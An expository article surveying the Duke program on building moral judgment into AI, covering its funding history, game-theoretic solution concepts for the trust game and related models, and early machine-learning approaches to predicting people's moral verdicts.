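# The Duke program on moral decision-making for AI: game theory, machine learning and moral philosophy

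## What was the Duke program, and what did it set out to build?

The Duke program is a line of research on how to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems the ability to make moral judgments. It began at Duke University in 2015, when the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong won a grant for a project called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". They planned to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions that involve several parties, so that it could be used to identify some acts as wrong. They also planned to collect people's judgments about moral cases and train a program to predict such judgments. They and their co-workers took the idea furthest in deciding which patient gets a donated kidney.

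Conitzer was then a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy, and had written his doctoral thesis on the computational side of combining many people's preferences. Sinnott-Armstrong worked in ethics and had written on moral dilemmas and moral intuitions. Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist at Duke's Social Science Research Institute, became the group's third leader. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), the program's five-page framework paper, appeared in the grant's second year. It describes both routes and is the fullest statement of the plan.

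The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, reported that it had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the grantmaker added $1,186,000 because it judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Duke's share was $200,000, a little under 3 percent of the round. Conitzer's curriculum vitae lists a start date of September 1, 2015 and a planned length of three years, with Conitzer as principal investigator and Sinnott-Armstrong as co-investigator.

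Several other winners in the same round also wanted machines to learn what people value, but they planned to infer it from behavior. One of them, Owain Evans, pointed out in his project summary that existing algorithms for this assume people always choose the best action for their goals, which is typically false. The Duke team planned to ask people what they thought was right or wrong. This avoids having to infer values from behavior, but it makes the results depend on how good people's stated judgments are.

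### Why consequences were not enough

Most AI systems that make decisions choose actions by rating their outcomes. The standard method, expected utility maximization, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total. This resembles consequentialism, the ethical view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. In utilitarianism, the best-known form, the best act is the one that produces the largest sum of everyone's welfare.

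The team objected that people judge acts by more than this. Their grant summary, which the Future of Life Institute keeps on record as *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists rights (such as privacy), roles (such as those in a family), past actions (such as promises), and motives and intentions. They wrote that nobody had yet built these factors into AI systems.

Their main example in the framework paper is a healthy patient whose organs could save two or even five others. A program that only counts deaths would recommend killing the patient for the organs, which most people think is immoral. Conitzer and colleagues note that philosophers and psychologists have explained this reaction in several ways, citing the difference between killing and letting die, the surgeon's intention to kill, a general rule against killing, the patient's rights, and the duties of a doctor.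 The example does not refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist can answer that people would avoid hospitals that did this, so the full consequences would be terrible. But the team wanted systems whose decisions a wide range of people could accept, so it mattered that most people reject the answer the simple calculation gives.

Conitzer and colleagues argued for a general framework rather than fixing such cases one at a time, with one rule for surgeons and another for self-driving cars. They accepted that separate rules might work within a single application, but based their argument on the history of AI. When somebody finds a better algorithm for planning under uncertainty, people working on different applications can use it at once, because they all describe their problems in the same mathematical terms. Ethics had no such common terms, so each developer of a system that faces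 moral decisions would have to start again with ad hoc rules. To supply common terms, moral philosophers would need to replace vague criteria with a theory, presumably a quantitative one, that specifies which particular acts are wrong across a wide range of situations.

This is a reasonable bet, but it rests only on an analogy with planning problems, which share a structure that mathematicians could write down. The project had to find out whether the considerations that govern organ donation, car crashes and broken promises also share such a structure.

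### What the team promised

The grant summary and its technical abstract contain five undertakings, which the numbers below keep apart:

1. Find the morally relevant features. The team would review theories in moral philosophy, run surveys in moral psychology, and use machine learning to locate the factors that affect people's judgments.
2. Make those features precise enough for a computer, by using and extending game theory and social choice theory.
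3. Work out how to weigh features against each other when they conflict, with the same two theories.
4. Build an AI system "capable of making plausible moral judgments and decisions in realistic scenarios".
5. Help people correct their own moral judgments, by letting them compare their verdicts with the system's and so notice bias, partiality or a factor they had overlooked.

The team committed itself to some of these more firmly than others. It wrote "we will" about the features, their precision and their weights, and stated that the working system was its goal. It wrote only that it hoped the work would eventually lead to highly advanced AI that makes moral judgments and acts on them, and the benefit to people's own judgment was to follow from that.

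The plan to learn from people's judgments is also hard to reconcile with the promise to correct them, since a program that learns from flawed verdicts will probably learn the flaws. In the framework paper, the team replied that one person's idiosyncratic mistakes may cancel out when a program combines many people's views, and that a trained program can disagree with some of the examples it learned from. It might also find general principles that nobody had noticed. The first reply works only for mistakes that people do not share. Conitzer acknowledged this limit in an interview that the news site Futurism published first and the Future of Life Institute republished as *The Evolution of AI* (2016). He said that the same survey a hundred years earlier would have produced far more racist and sexist answers, and that people a hundred years from now may be appalled at how we treat animals. He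 saw a risk of getting stuck at the present level of moral development.

### The ideas the plan relied on

Some philosophers use "moral dilemma" strictly, to mean a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Conitzer and colleagues used the term for more or less any moral choice, such as a person's decision about how much money to return to a stranger who trusted her.

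A morally relevant feature is a property of an act or a person that bears on whether the act is right. For a computer to use a feature, it must have a value, such as whether the act breaks a promise (yes or no) or how many people will probably die (a number). In the framework paper, the Duke researchers suggest that the features in a car crash would include the expected deaths from each maneuver and who was at fault. They wanted abstract features that apply across many domains, such as harm, fairness or loyalty, more than an exhaustive list for each domain.

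In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties make choices that affect one another. To describe one, a researcher states who the players are, what each can do and when, and each player's payoff from every possible outcome, which is a number measuring how well that player does. Game theory appealed to the team because betrayal, gratitude and loyalty all arise between people who act on one another in turn, and because AI researchers already used its notation. But the usual methods of solving a game assume each player cares only about her own payoff, a problem the trust game illustrates.

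A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, as an email filter separates spam from other messages. Its builders supply training data, which are examples labeled with the right category, instead of writing the sorting rule by hand. The program then adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples reasonably well. Here each example would consist of a described case and a person's verdict on whether the act was right or wrong. The builders then test the classifier on cases it has not seen.

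Social choice is the theory of combining many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, as in an election. The team needed it because people disagree about morality. Some think it wrong to lie to protect a relative, while others think it permissible or even a duty. Conitzer and colleagues thought a moral AI could act without settling such questions. It could follow the values of one person or group, or it could use statistical models to predict many people's judgments and combine the predictions by voting.

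### From 2008 to Carnegie Mellon

The project drew on older work and outlived its first grant by several years.

- 2008: Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*, publish the forerunner of the game theory route.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute's grant starts.
- 2016: In a progress report from September, Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes three projects under way. The team is predicting people's moral ratings with machine learning, surveying people about which decisions a computer should make, and defining what it means to act ethically in a game.
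- 2017: The framework paper appears at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and wins an award for forward-looking ideas. In the fall Duke's first student team on the subject starts work.
- 2018: Rachel Freedman, an undergraduate on that team, publishes the first kidney paper with the three leaders and John Dickerson of the University of Maryland. The Templeton World Charity Foundation begins a follow-on grant.
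- 2020: The longer journal version of the kidney paper comes out.
- 2022: Conitzer moves to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

Students did much of the work in between. Duke's Bass Connections program pays for year-long research teams of students and faculty, and it supported four in a row on this subject, from fall 2017 to spring 2021. According to Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, the first team called its kidney surveys the "bottom-up" approach because they started from new data on what people think. Its "top-down" approach started from ethical theory and game theory. Online participants played the trust game and then rated how wrong each player's actions were. The team also asked people whether humans or computers should make various decisions.

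A year later, the second team organized its work around three problems, which it described in Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*. The pluralism problem was how to account for the variety in people's moral responses. To address it, the team built a prototype website and collected preliminary data about kidneys. The new situation problem was how to get useful guidance in cases the developers had not foreseen, and the team continued its work on the trust game to address this. The adoptability problem was how to make a moral AI that everyone in society would be willing to use, which the team left for later. The fourth team, in Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*, still called the kidney work a pilot study, so the general framework was still some way from complete five years after the grant began.

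The program was also cheap by the standards of AI research. Conitzer's list of grants includes $24,200 from Bass Connections for the first student team and $25,000 for each of the next two. The Templeton grant was $205,147. With the original $200,000, these awards total about $479,000 and started between 2015 and 2019, but other grants and a Guggenheim fellowship also supported Conitzer while he worked on the framework paper.

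The Templeton money funded a narrower aim than the one set out in 2015. Schaich Borg directed the project, which ran from July 2018 to August 2020 and addressed the last of the five promises, improving human judgment. The team would study how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, measure how judgments vary within and between groups, combine them to guide social choices, and find out how to present advice so that people would listen to it. The funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation, stated in *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* that such algorithms "cannot replace human moral judgment" and that people must stay in the loop. The original abstract had described future machines that would act on their own moral judgments, but by 2018 the team was describing something closer to an adviser. A later Duke University article, *For Duke Researchers,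 Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest*, calls it a "moral GPS" and mentions a further $1 million from OpenAI.

### Ordinary decisions and rogue machines

Conitzer's team was working on hard choices that people already face and that software was starting to make for them, such as whether a self-driving car should hit the car ahead or swerve and perhaps hurt pedestrians. "This doesn't require superintelligent AI," he said in the 2016 interview. The Future of Life Institute ran its grant round amid public warnings about superintelligent machines and funded some work on them, but Conitzer said that AI which decides to wipe out humanity was not a realistic threat at the time and would not be for a long while. He did think it sensible to consider the more distant questions "a little bit ahead", since human-like AI might be only decades off.

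His own interests have since moved toward those questions. At Carnegie Mellon he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. According to the university's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, the lab opened with $3.5 million from two donors. That is more than seven times the total of the Duke awards. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, he explains why he cares about existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. He worries that AI systems that each stubbornly pursue their own objectives will reach outcomes far worse for everyone than cooperation would have brought.

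Conitzer now also heads a group called Conceptual Research on Safe AI. In his slides for a talk about that work, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he considers the possibility that people could not give a far more capable system useful feedback on its decisions, much as a dog could not advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The Duke program assumed that people could give useful feedback, and it used cases that an ordinary survey participant could understand and judge.

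## How could game theory tell right from wrong?

The framework paper explains the game theory route mainly through one example, the trust game. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced this game in 1995. An experimenter gives player 1 some money, say $100. She may hand any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of this money to player 1. For example, if she hands over $50, he receives $150, and if he then returns $75, she ends up with $125 and he ends up with $75.

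Conitzer and colleagues draw a smaller version of the game in extensive form, a tree with a decision at each branching point and both players' payoffs at each end point. Player 1 gives $0, $50 or $100, and player 2 returns some multiple of $100, so the game can end in seven ways.

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
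| $0 | $0 | nothing to return | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

Game theorists usually solve such a tree by backward induction. They start with the last decisions, choose what is best for the player who decides there, and work back to the start. If player 2 cares only about his own money, he returns nothing, whether he holds $150 or $300. Player 1 foresees that she will end with $100 if she gives nothing, $50 if she gives $50, and nothing if she gives everything, so she gives nothing. The solution is (100, 0), with player 1's payoff first. Both players would prefer (150, 50) or (200, 100), but those outcomes require player 2 to return money.

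In experiments, people generally give money in both roles. One common explanation is that people cannot do the full analysis in their heads. Conitzer and colleagues doubted this because the trust game is so simple. They thought many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has given him money, and that player 1 expects him to feel this way.

Their explanation is plausible, but the behavior alone does not establish it. Player 1 might give money because she is generous or likes to gamble, and player 2 might return some because he prefers equal shares. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews the difficulties of using the game to measure trust. Rigdon points out in *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games* that economists also built their models of social preferences after seeing the data, so the models agree on most of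 it. Rigdon tried to distinguish the models by varying what players knew about the payoffs. The results supported strong reciprocity, a readiness to reward cooperation and punish its absence even at a cost to oneself. This suggests that people respond to what the other player did as well as to the final split of the money, which is what the Duke team needed.

### Solving the game more than once

Joshua Letchford, Conitzer and Kamal Jain had already proposed a way to model this behavior in 2008. They defined a new solution concept, a rule for working out what players do in a game, given its structure and their preferences. According to their abstract in the conference volume *Internet and Network Economics*, they start from the ordinary solution and then repeatedly solve the game again, assuming the players can trust each other. They gave two step-by-step definitions of the concept, proved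 them equivalent, and supplied a fast algorithm for one of them.

The players' preferences change from one round to the next. As Conitzer and colleagues later summarized it in the framework paper, player 2 comes to want player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have received in that solution. The steps below apply that summary to the tree above, assuming that player 2 otherwise still wants as much money as possible.

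1. Ordinary backward induction gives (100, 0). Player 2 now wants player 1 to end with at least $100.
2. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 returns $100, because she would otherwise end with only $50. If she gives $100, he returns $100, which leaves her with exactly $100. She does best by giving $50, so the solution moves to (150, 50).
3. Player 2 now wants her to end with at least $150, provided that he ends with at least $50. If she gives $100, only (200, 100) meets both conditions, so he returns $200. She now does best by giving everything.
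4. When the players solve the game again, nothing changes. No end point gives either of them more than (200, 100) without giving the other less.

Trust makes both players better off in each round until no further joint gain is possible. The example also shows why one correction is not enough. After the first correction, player 2 only makes sure that player 1 does not lose by trusting him, and she gives only half of her money.

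However, the even-looking result depends partly on the coarse amounts in the tree. Suppose player 2 can return multiples of $50. In the second step he would return $50 if she gave $50 and $100 if she gave $100, so she would end with $100 whatever she did. If she then kept her money, the process would stop at (100, 0) and trust would never begin. If she gave everything, it would stop at (100, 200) and player 2 would take the whole gain. The framework paper's summary does not specify how a player should choose between equally good actions, although that choice determines the outcome here. It also suggests that the concept protects player 1 from losing money by trusting but does not guarantee her a fair share of the gain.

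In their slides for the framework paper, Conitzer and colleagues give a second example, the Parking Game. One driver can wait, which gives her 3 and the other driver 0, or move aside. If she moves aside, the other driver can pass, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal her parking spot, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish second driver would steal the spot, so the first driver waits. When the players solve the game again, the second driver wants her to get at least the 3 she could have had by waiting. He would pass, so she moves aside, and both do better than if she had waited. There is no tie to break, and the verdict that stealing the spot is wrong matches what most people would say.

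We can use the concept to judge actions by calling an action wrong if a player with the final preferences would not take it. In the trust game, keeping all $300 is then wrong. Returning only $100 is also wrong, although it leaves player 1 with as much as she had at the start, and many people would call it stingy rather than a betrayal. Classifying actions only as right or wrong does not capture this difference.

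The concept also covers only two-player games with perfect information, in which each player can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess but not in poker. Conitzer and colleagues leave games with more players or hidden information to further work. The two-player limit is a serious one for ethics, because players' actions can harm people outside the game. Suppose a contractor bribes an official, who can then award him the contract or pocket the bribe and do nothing. With the people harmed by the corrupt contract left out, this has the same structure as the trust game, so the concept would count pocketing the bribe as wrong and awarding the contract as right.

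### Could a modeler write betrayal into the payoffs?

Payoffs in game theory can include a player's concern for others, not just money, so a skeptic might say that none of this needs a new solution concept. "Pure altruism, that's very easy to address in game theory," Conitzer said in the 2016 interview that Kumar reproduces. He thought the harder case was a person who feels she owes something because of what another person did earlier.

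The trust game bears this out. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, describe a standard formula for altruism in which each player maximizes

(1 − α) × her own payoff + α × the sum of everyone's payoffs,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how altruistic she is. Once player 1 has given $100, the sum is $300 however player 2 divides it. For any α below 1, he therefore still prefers to keep everything. Player 1, on the other hand, creates $200 by giving everything, and if her α is above one third she will do so even though she expects nothing back. Two altruists of this kind end at (0, 300). A player 2 who disliked inequality would return some money, but he would do the same if he had won the $300 in a lottery and player 1 had done nothing for him.

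Whether an act is a betrayal depends on what happened before it. In the framework paper's account, an agent betrays another who has knowingly enabled him either to benefit them both or to benefit himself even more while significantly hurting the one who trusted him, if he chooses the second option. Conitzer and colleagues concluded that a modeler has to solve the game to find out whether one player ought to care about the other's well-being, and so cannot build the players' concern for each other into the payoffs beforehand.

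This claim is too strong if read literally. Only one series of moves leads to each end point in a game tree, so a modeler can adjust the payoffs there to reflect those moves. At (0, 300), player 1 trusted player 2 and player 2 kept everything, so the modeler can subtract a penalty for betrayal from player 2's payoff. If the penalty is more than $200 there and more than $100 at (100, 200), player 2 prefers to return $200. Ordinary backward induction then leads to (200, 100).

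*Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) develops this approach more systematically. It pairs the trust game with a "conscience" game, which the players play with the same moves. In the conscience game, the fair outcome is an equal split of the extra money that the gift creates. Players differ in how much weight they give this game, and player 1 is unsure of player 2's weight. Depending on her beliefs about him, any amount can be the best one for her to send, and he can return different amounts. So an ordinary game can produce a wide range of trusting behavior if someone has already specified what is fair.

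A weaker version of the Duke claim still holds. Suppose we change a branch that nobody takes, so that player 1 loses her $100 if she does not hand it over. If she gives it all and player 2 keeps it all, the moves and payoffs, (0, 300), are the same as before. But she would have lost the money anyway, so it is much harder to say that he betrayed her. To set the penalty correctly, the modeler has to know what player 1 could have had if she had acted differently.

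In the trust game this is easy, because the alternative is an end point and the modeler can read $100 off the tree. In larger games, her alternative may lead to more decisions by player 2, including ones where he could betray her again. What she gave up depends on what he would have done, which depends on what he would have owed her there, so the modeler can no longer fill in the penalties one at a time. The 2008 concept offers a way to calculate them by using each solution as the baseline for the next. This is more convenient and general, which helps a machine that has to deal with situations nobody has annotated in advance, but it does not show that ordinary payoffs cannot represent betrayal.

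### What economists had already built

Conitzer also said in the 2016 interview that this sense of owing somebody was missing from the game theory literature. That was an overstatement, because economists had been working since 1989 on psychological game theory, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as on outcomes. For instance, player 2's guilt about keeping the money might be proportional to how much he thinks player 1 expected to get back.

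Matthew Rabin published the best-known model of reciprocity in 1993. In it, people care about their own payoffs but also gain from being kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are unkind. The economist Robert Sugden, quoted in Collins's *The Paradox of Trust*, writes that a player is kinder the more she benefits the other by giving up some of her own payoff. Rabin's model left out the order of moves. In 2004, four years before the paper by Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's *A theory of sequential reciprocity* extended the idea to game trees, defined a new solution concept for it and proved that a solution exists.

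Kindness is a poor explanation of trust, though. Suppose player 1 gives $100 because she is certain that player 2 will return $200. Giving is then her most profitable choice, so she sacrifices nothing. By Rabin's measure she has not been kind, so player 2 has no kindness to repay and keeps the money. But then she was wrong to expect the $200. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, call this the "Paradox of Trust". Their own theory avoids it by assuming instead that people want to do their part in practices that benefit everyone involved, as long as the others do theirs. They call this motive reciprocal cooperation.

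The 2008 concept also avoids the paradox. What player 2 owes depends on what player 1 could otherwise have had, not on whether she expected to profit. This seems right, since we can betray a business partner who trusted us only for her own gain. But the concept doesn't account for beliefs, and the framework paper's description of betrayal includes the word "knowingly". If player 1 pressed the wrong button and gave $100 by mistake, the game tree and the 2008 solution would not change. A psychological game could treat the mistake differently.

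Past moves can affect players' choices without changing what they value. The computer scientist Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, considers players who are indifferent between two actions. In his simplest example, player 1 decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. Neither player's decision affects their own payoff, so neither has a selfish reason to prefer one action. But if player 2 is friendly only to those who have been friendly to him, player 1 does best by being friendly, and both get 1. This departs from ordinary backward induction, in which a decision depends only on what can still happen after it. Megiddo notes that a player may break ties based on the path that led to the decision and even on other parts of the game tree.

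His idea would break the tie in the finer version of the trust game, where player 1 gets $100 whatever she does. The friendly choice is to give everything, which leaves her with $100 and player 2 with $200. But the idea would not make player 2 pay anything back in the original game, because he loses every dollar he returns and so has no tie to break.

*Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) comes closer to moral judgment. López-Pérez wanted one simple model to account for four experimental findings: many people cooperate against their material interest, they do so reciprocally, they often punish unkind behavior, and what happened earlier in a game usually affects their choices. The model explains these findings by assuming that people dislike breaking norms, which is a natural way to describe player 2's reluctance to keep the money. A machine using the model would still need a way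 to determine which norms apply in a new situation. The Duke concept, also from 2008, tries to work this out from the structure of the game.

Murray and colleagues take a more commercial view of trust. In their limited-trust equilibrium, each player helps to raise the total payoff as long as she gives up no more than a fixed amount, δ, compared with her most selfish option. Their example is a person who gives up a bus seat to an injured stranger. The limit stops a player from ruining herself for others. She may give up €1 so that someone else gains €2, but refuse to give up €100 so that someone else gains €200. When they simulated pairs of players with similar limits over many random games, each player gained on average about δ more per game than in ordinary play. For every game in which a player lost δ, she gained 3δ in another.

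In the trust game, a player 1 whose limit is $100 would give everything even if she expected nothing back, because this raises the total from $100 to $300. But the total does not change when player 2 returns money, so the rule does not require him to return any. Player 1 can only hope to be rewarded in a later game. The model gives a good reason to be generous among people who meet repeatedly, but it does not explain why keeping the money would be wrong.

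Other proposals draw on Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. In a Kantian equilibrium, as some economists define it, each player asks which action she would like everybody to take. This works well when all players face the same choice, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake. But in the trust game, one player gives and the other returns, so it is unclear what acting in the same way would mean.

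*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017) analyzes a trust game in which player 1 can either take a certain $10 or trust player 2, which brings her $15 or nothing. The paper adds a "Kantian value", an idea simpler than Kant's own, to her payoff from trusting and calculates how large it must be for a given pattern of play to be an equilibrium. If half of all second players honor her trust, for example, she can expect $7.50 from trusting, so a Kantian value of $2.50 would make her indifferent between the two options. A program can use this number, but the number only measures how people behave, so it cannot show that their behavior is wrong.

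Most of these models were built to explain or predict what people do, and the 2008 abstract likewise describes its aim as modeling trusting behavior. The Duke team wanted to use such a model to determine what an AI system should do. Accurate predictions are some evidence that a model suits this purpose, since people often act on their moral views. But they are not enough, because people also act against those views, as when they break a promise and then feel bad about it.

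### What the tree leaves out

These methods can use only the information in the game. Conitzer and colleagues show the problem with a runaway train. It will kill one innocent person, player 2, unless player 1 switches it to another track, where it will kill another, player 3. In the slides, the payoffs are (0, −100, 0) if player 1 does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if she switches the train, so the two branches differ only in which player dies. Many philosophers and many other people think it is wrong to switch the train, because player 1 would be doing harm instead of allowing it. The words "do nothing" and "switch" help a human reader, but they are not formally part of the game.

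The team proposes to fix this by slightly extending the extensive form so that one action at every decision is labelled "passive". Here, that action would be leaving the train alone. The two branches would then be mathematically distinguishable.

Conitzer and colleagues do not say who would assign the label. For the train, the passive action seems obvious, since it is whatever would happen if player 1 were not there. It is less obvious for a self-driving car rounding a bend. Being passive could mean holding the wheel still, which would take the car off the road, or following the lane, which requires constant steering. A person could decide this for a handful of examples, but an AI system acting alone would need a rule for identifying the passive action, and that rule would contain part of the moral theory.

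The label also has no effect until a solution concept uses it, and the team did not propose one that does. The simplest rule would forbid any action that causes harm unless it is passive. This would forbid player 1 from switching the train even to save five people, which many people think she may do. A milder rule would count harm from an active choice as, say, k times as bad as harm from a passive one. With any k above 1, player 1 should leave the train alone when one life is at stake on each track. For her to be allowed to kill one person to save five, k must be below 5. But a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others is also choosing between one active killing and five passive deaths. Forbidding this requires k to be above 5, so no single value gives both of the answers that most people want.

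The tree leaves out more than the difference between acting and not acting. The surgeon would use the patient's death as a means to save the others, while the person on the second track happens to be there. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this difference explains our different reactions. If it does, a game would have to record which harms are part of the plan and which are side effects, which the passive label does not do.

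The game tree also leaves out roles. The slides relabel the same tree with "save own patient" and "save someone else's patient". A doctor who can save only one of two people faces the same payoffs as player 1 at the railway switch, but here both choices are active. The moral difference may instead come from the doctor's duty to her own patient. Roles are also missing from the case of a parent who lets a child starve, where the passive choice is clearly the wrong one. To handle these cases, the modeler would need to add relationships and duties to the game, and rules for how they interact.

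Conitzer and colleagues also discuss desert, meaning what a person deserves. They point out that some cases need no new notation. If player 2 deserves to lose money because he cheated earlier in the same game, a solution concept that looks at past moves might already take this into account. The difficulty comes from events outside the game, such as a crime for which one of the players was previously convicted. A modeler could extend the game to include the crime, but would then have to decide how much of each person's life to include. The team suggests that the representation might need added information about desert, "according to some theory of desert", but does not choose a theory.

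People often answer the same dilemma differently when its wording changes or when a series of dilemmas comes in a different order. A tree removes these framing effects because it contains neither the wording nor the order of the questions. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a system meant to predict human judgments has to reproduce framing effects, while a system meant to judge coherently may have to avoid them. In the slides, they ask how to capture framing and whether to capture it at all.

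This question also applies to the passive label. Consequentialists often think that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, and that we react to it much as we react to a change of wording. To them, the symmetry of the runaway train is the correct result, and adding the label would build a human bias into the mathematics. A defender of the distinction would reply that the tree is incomplete without the label. Game theory cannot settle this disagreement, because whoever writes down the game has to take a side first.

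A later paper, Naumov and Yew's *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2021), takes a different direction and develops a logic for reasoning about dilemmas. It defines an agent or group as facing an ethical dilemma between several statements if it is forced to make a conscious choice about which of them will be true. Player 1 at the railway switch faces one between "player 2 dies" and "player 3 dies". Naumov and Yew proved that this notion cannot be defined in terms of blameworthiness, which already had a formal definition. Their main result is a complete set of axioms for a version that takes account of sacrifice, in games with perfect information. A machine could use such a logic to recognize that it faces a dilemma, but the definition does not tell it which option to choose.

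### What became of the route

In September 2016, the game theory work seemed to be going well. Kumar wrote in a progress report for the Future of Life Institute that the team had defined a new concept of acting ethically in a game and outlined an axiomatic proof to justify it. Such a proof usually starts from a few requirements that any reasonable concept should meet and shows that the proposed concept follows from them. The proof would have answered the obvious objection that the 2008 approach's rule for changing preferences is only one of many that would make people trustworthy in the trust game.

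The team had also designed a heuristic algorithm, which usually finds good answers but doesn't guarantee them. The report calls it apparently "highly effective". Letchford and his co-authors already had a fast algorithm for their concept in 2008, so the switch to a heuristic suggests that the new concept was harder to compute, perhaps because it covered more kinds of games. The team planned to test its concepts on people playing variants of the trust game and use the results to refine the concepts. It had begun to build software that would let participants in different places play each other online at the same time.

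Searches by title and topic found no later publication of the new concept, the proof or the algorithm. The work may have appeared under a different name or become part of other work. But the framework paper, published a few months after the progress report, mentions only the 2008 concept as work already done. Duke's student teams collected data on the trust game, but no published test of the ethical concepts against those data has turned up. Game theory still has a smaller role in the framework paper, where its verdict could become one input to a model trained on human judgments.

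Conitzer continued to work on game theory, with a different aim. In the slides for a later talk, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer presents the Parking Game again and still cites only the 2008 paper for a solution concept that captures it. Most of the talk is about getting AI systems to cooperate without relying on moral feelings. On one slide, Conitzer asks whether we should give artificial agents "prosocial inclinations", and whether this would be a genuine solution or wishful thinking.

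Another example in the talk shows why good values may not be enough. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. Both care mainly about the quality of the whole service, which equals the lower of their choices, but each also gains slightly from being the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112, the other then does better by dropping to 80, and so on. The only stable result in this sequence is for both to choose 0, where each gets 11. That is about 90 percent less than they would get if both chose 100, even though they want almost the same thing.

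One remedy in the talk comes from Conitzer's work with Yuan Deng, a co-author of the framework paper, on disarmament games, in which players take turns giving up some of their own options. Conitzer illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the first player's program commits to cooperating with a probability of at least 40 percent. If the second player refuses to make a similar commitment, the first will defect the other 60 percent of the time. The second can then expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. It therefore has a selfish reason to match the commitment, and the players can continue in small steps until both cooperate.

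Unlike the 2008 concept, which changes only what the players want, disarmament changes only their options, so it can work between agents that have no moral preferences. It also requires a way to make binding and visible commitments one piece at a time, which people in a trust game do not have. Software can make such commitments more easily, for example by letting another program read its code. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* bases a research agenda on such differences between AI agents and people. The aim is to work out how game theory applies to very capable AI systems, and above all how such systems could come to cooperate.

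## How was a machine to learn from people's moral judgments?

The second route starts from people's moral judgments instead of a theory of how players should act. If a program trained on those judgments can predict people's answers to new dilemmas, it can supply a judgment when there is nobody to ask.

Conitzer and colleagues thought the language technology of the time was too weak for a program to learn moral judgment from ordinary descriptions of dilemmas. A researcher would first have to turn each dilemma into a list of feature values, and the program would learn only from those lists and people's verdicts.

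### A small example

Suppose researchers choose three yes-or-no features and ask one participant about five acts.

| Act | Injures someone | Breaks a promise | Prevents a death | Her verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man watches football at home after promising to help a friend move | no | yes | no | wrong |
| A woman misses a lunch she promised to attend because she is saving a stranger's life | no | yes | yes | not wrong |
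| A boy trips a classmate for fun and breaks her wrist | yes | no | no | wrong |
| A man shoves a pedestrian out of the path of a bus and breaks her wrist | yes | no | yes | not wrong |
| A woman refuses to lend a neighbor her car | no | no | no | not wrong |

The program now looks for a rule that fits the participant's verdicts. One rule that fits all five is a points system, which adds one point for an injury and one for a broken promise, subtracts one for preventing a death, and classifies an act as wrong if the total is 1 or more. Another is a decision tree, which is a series of questions. If the act prevents a death, the tree classifies it as not wrong. Otherwise, the tree classifies the act as wrong if it injures someone or breaks a promise.

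The two rules can disagree about a new case. A nurse has promised a patient never to restrain him, but she restrains him to stop him from killing someone, and breaks his arm. The points add up to 1, so her act is wrong under the first rule, but it is permissible under the tree. The five verdicts give no reason to prefer either rule, but a sixth verdict on a case like the nurse's would.

This problem grows quickly with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, but twenty allow more than a million, so nearly all combinations will be missing from any survey. The program has to estimate the features' combined effect, which may not be a simple sum. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, point out that many people see having five or ten dependent children as a reason to give a patient a kidney, but the children might count for less,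 or for nothing, if she has a conviction for child abuse.

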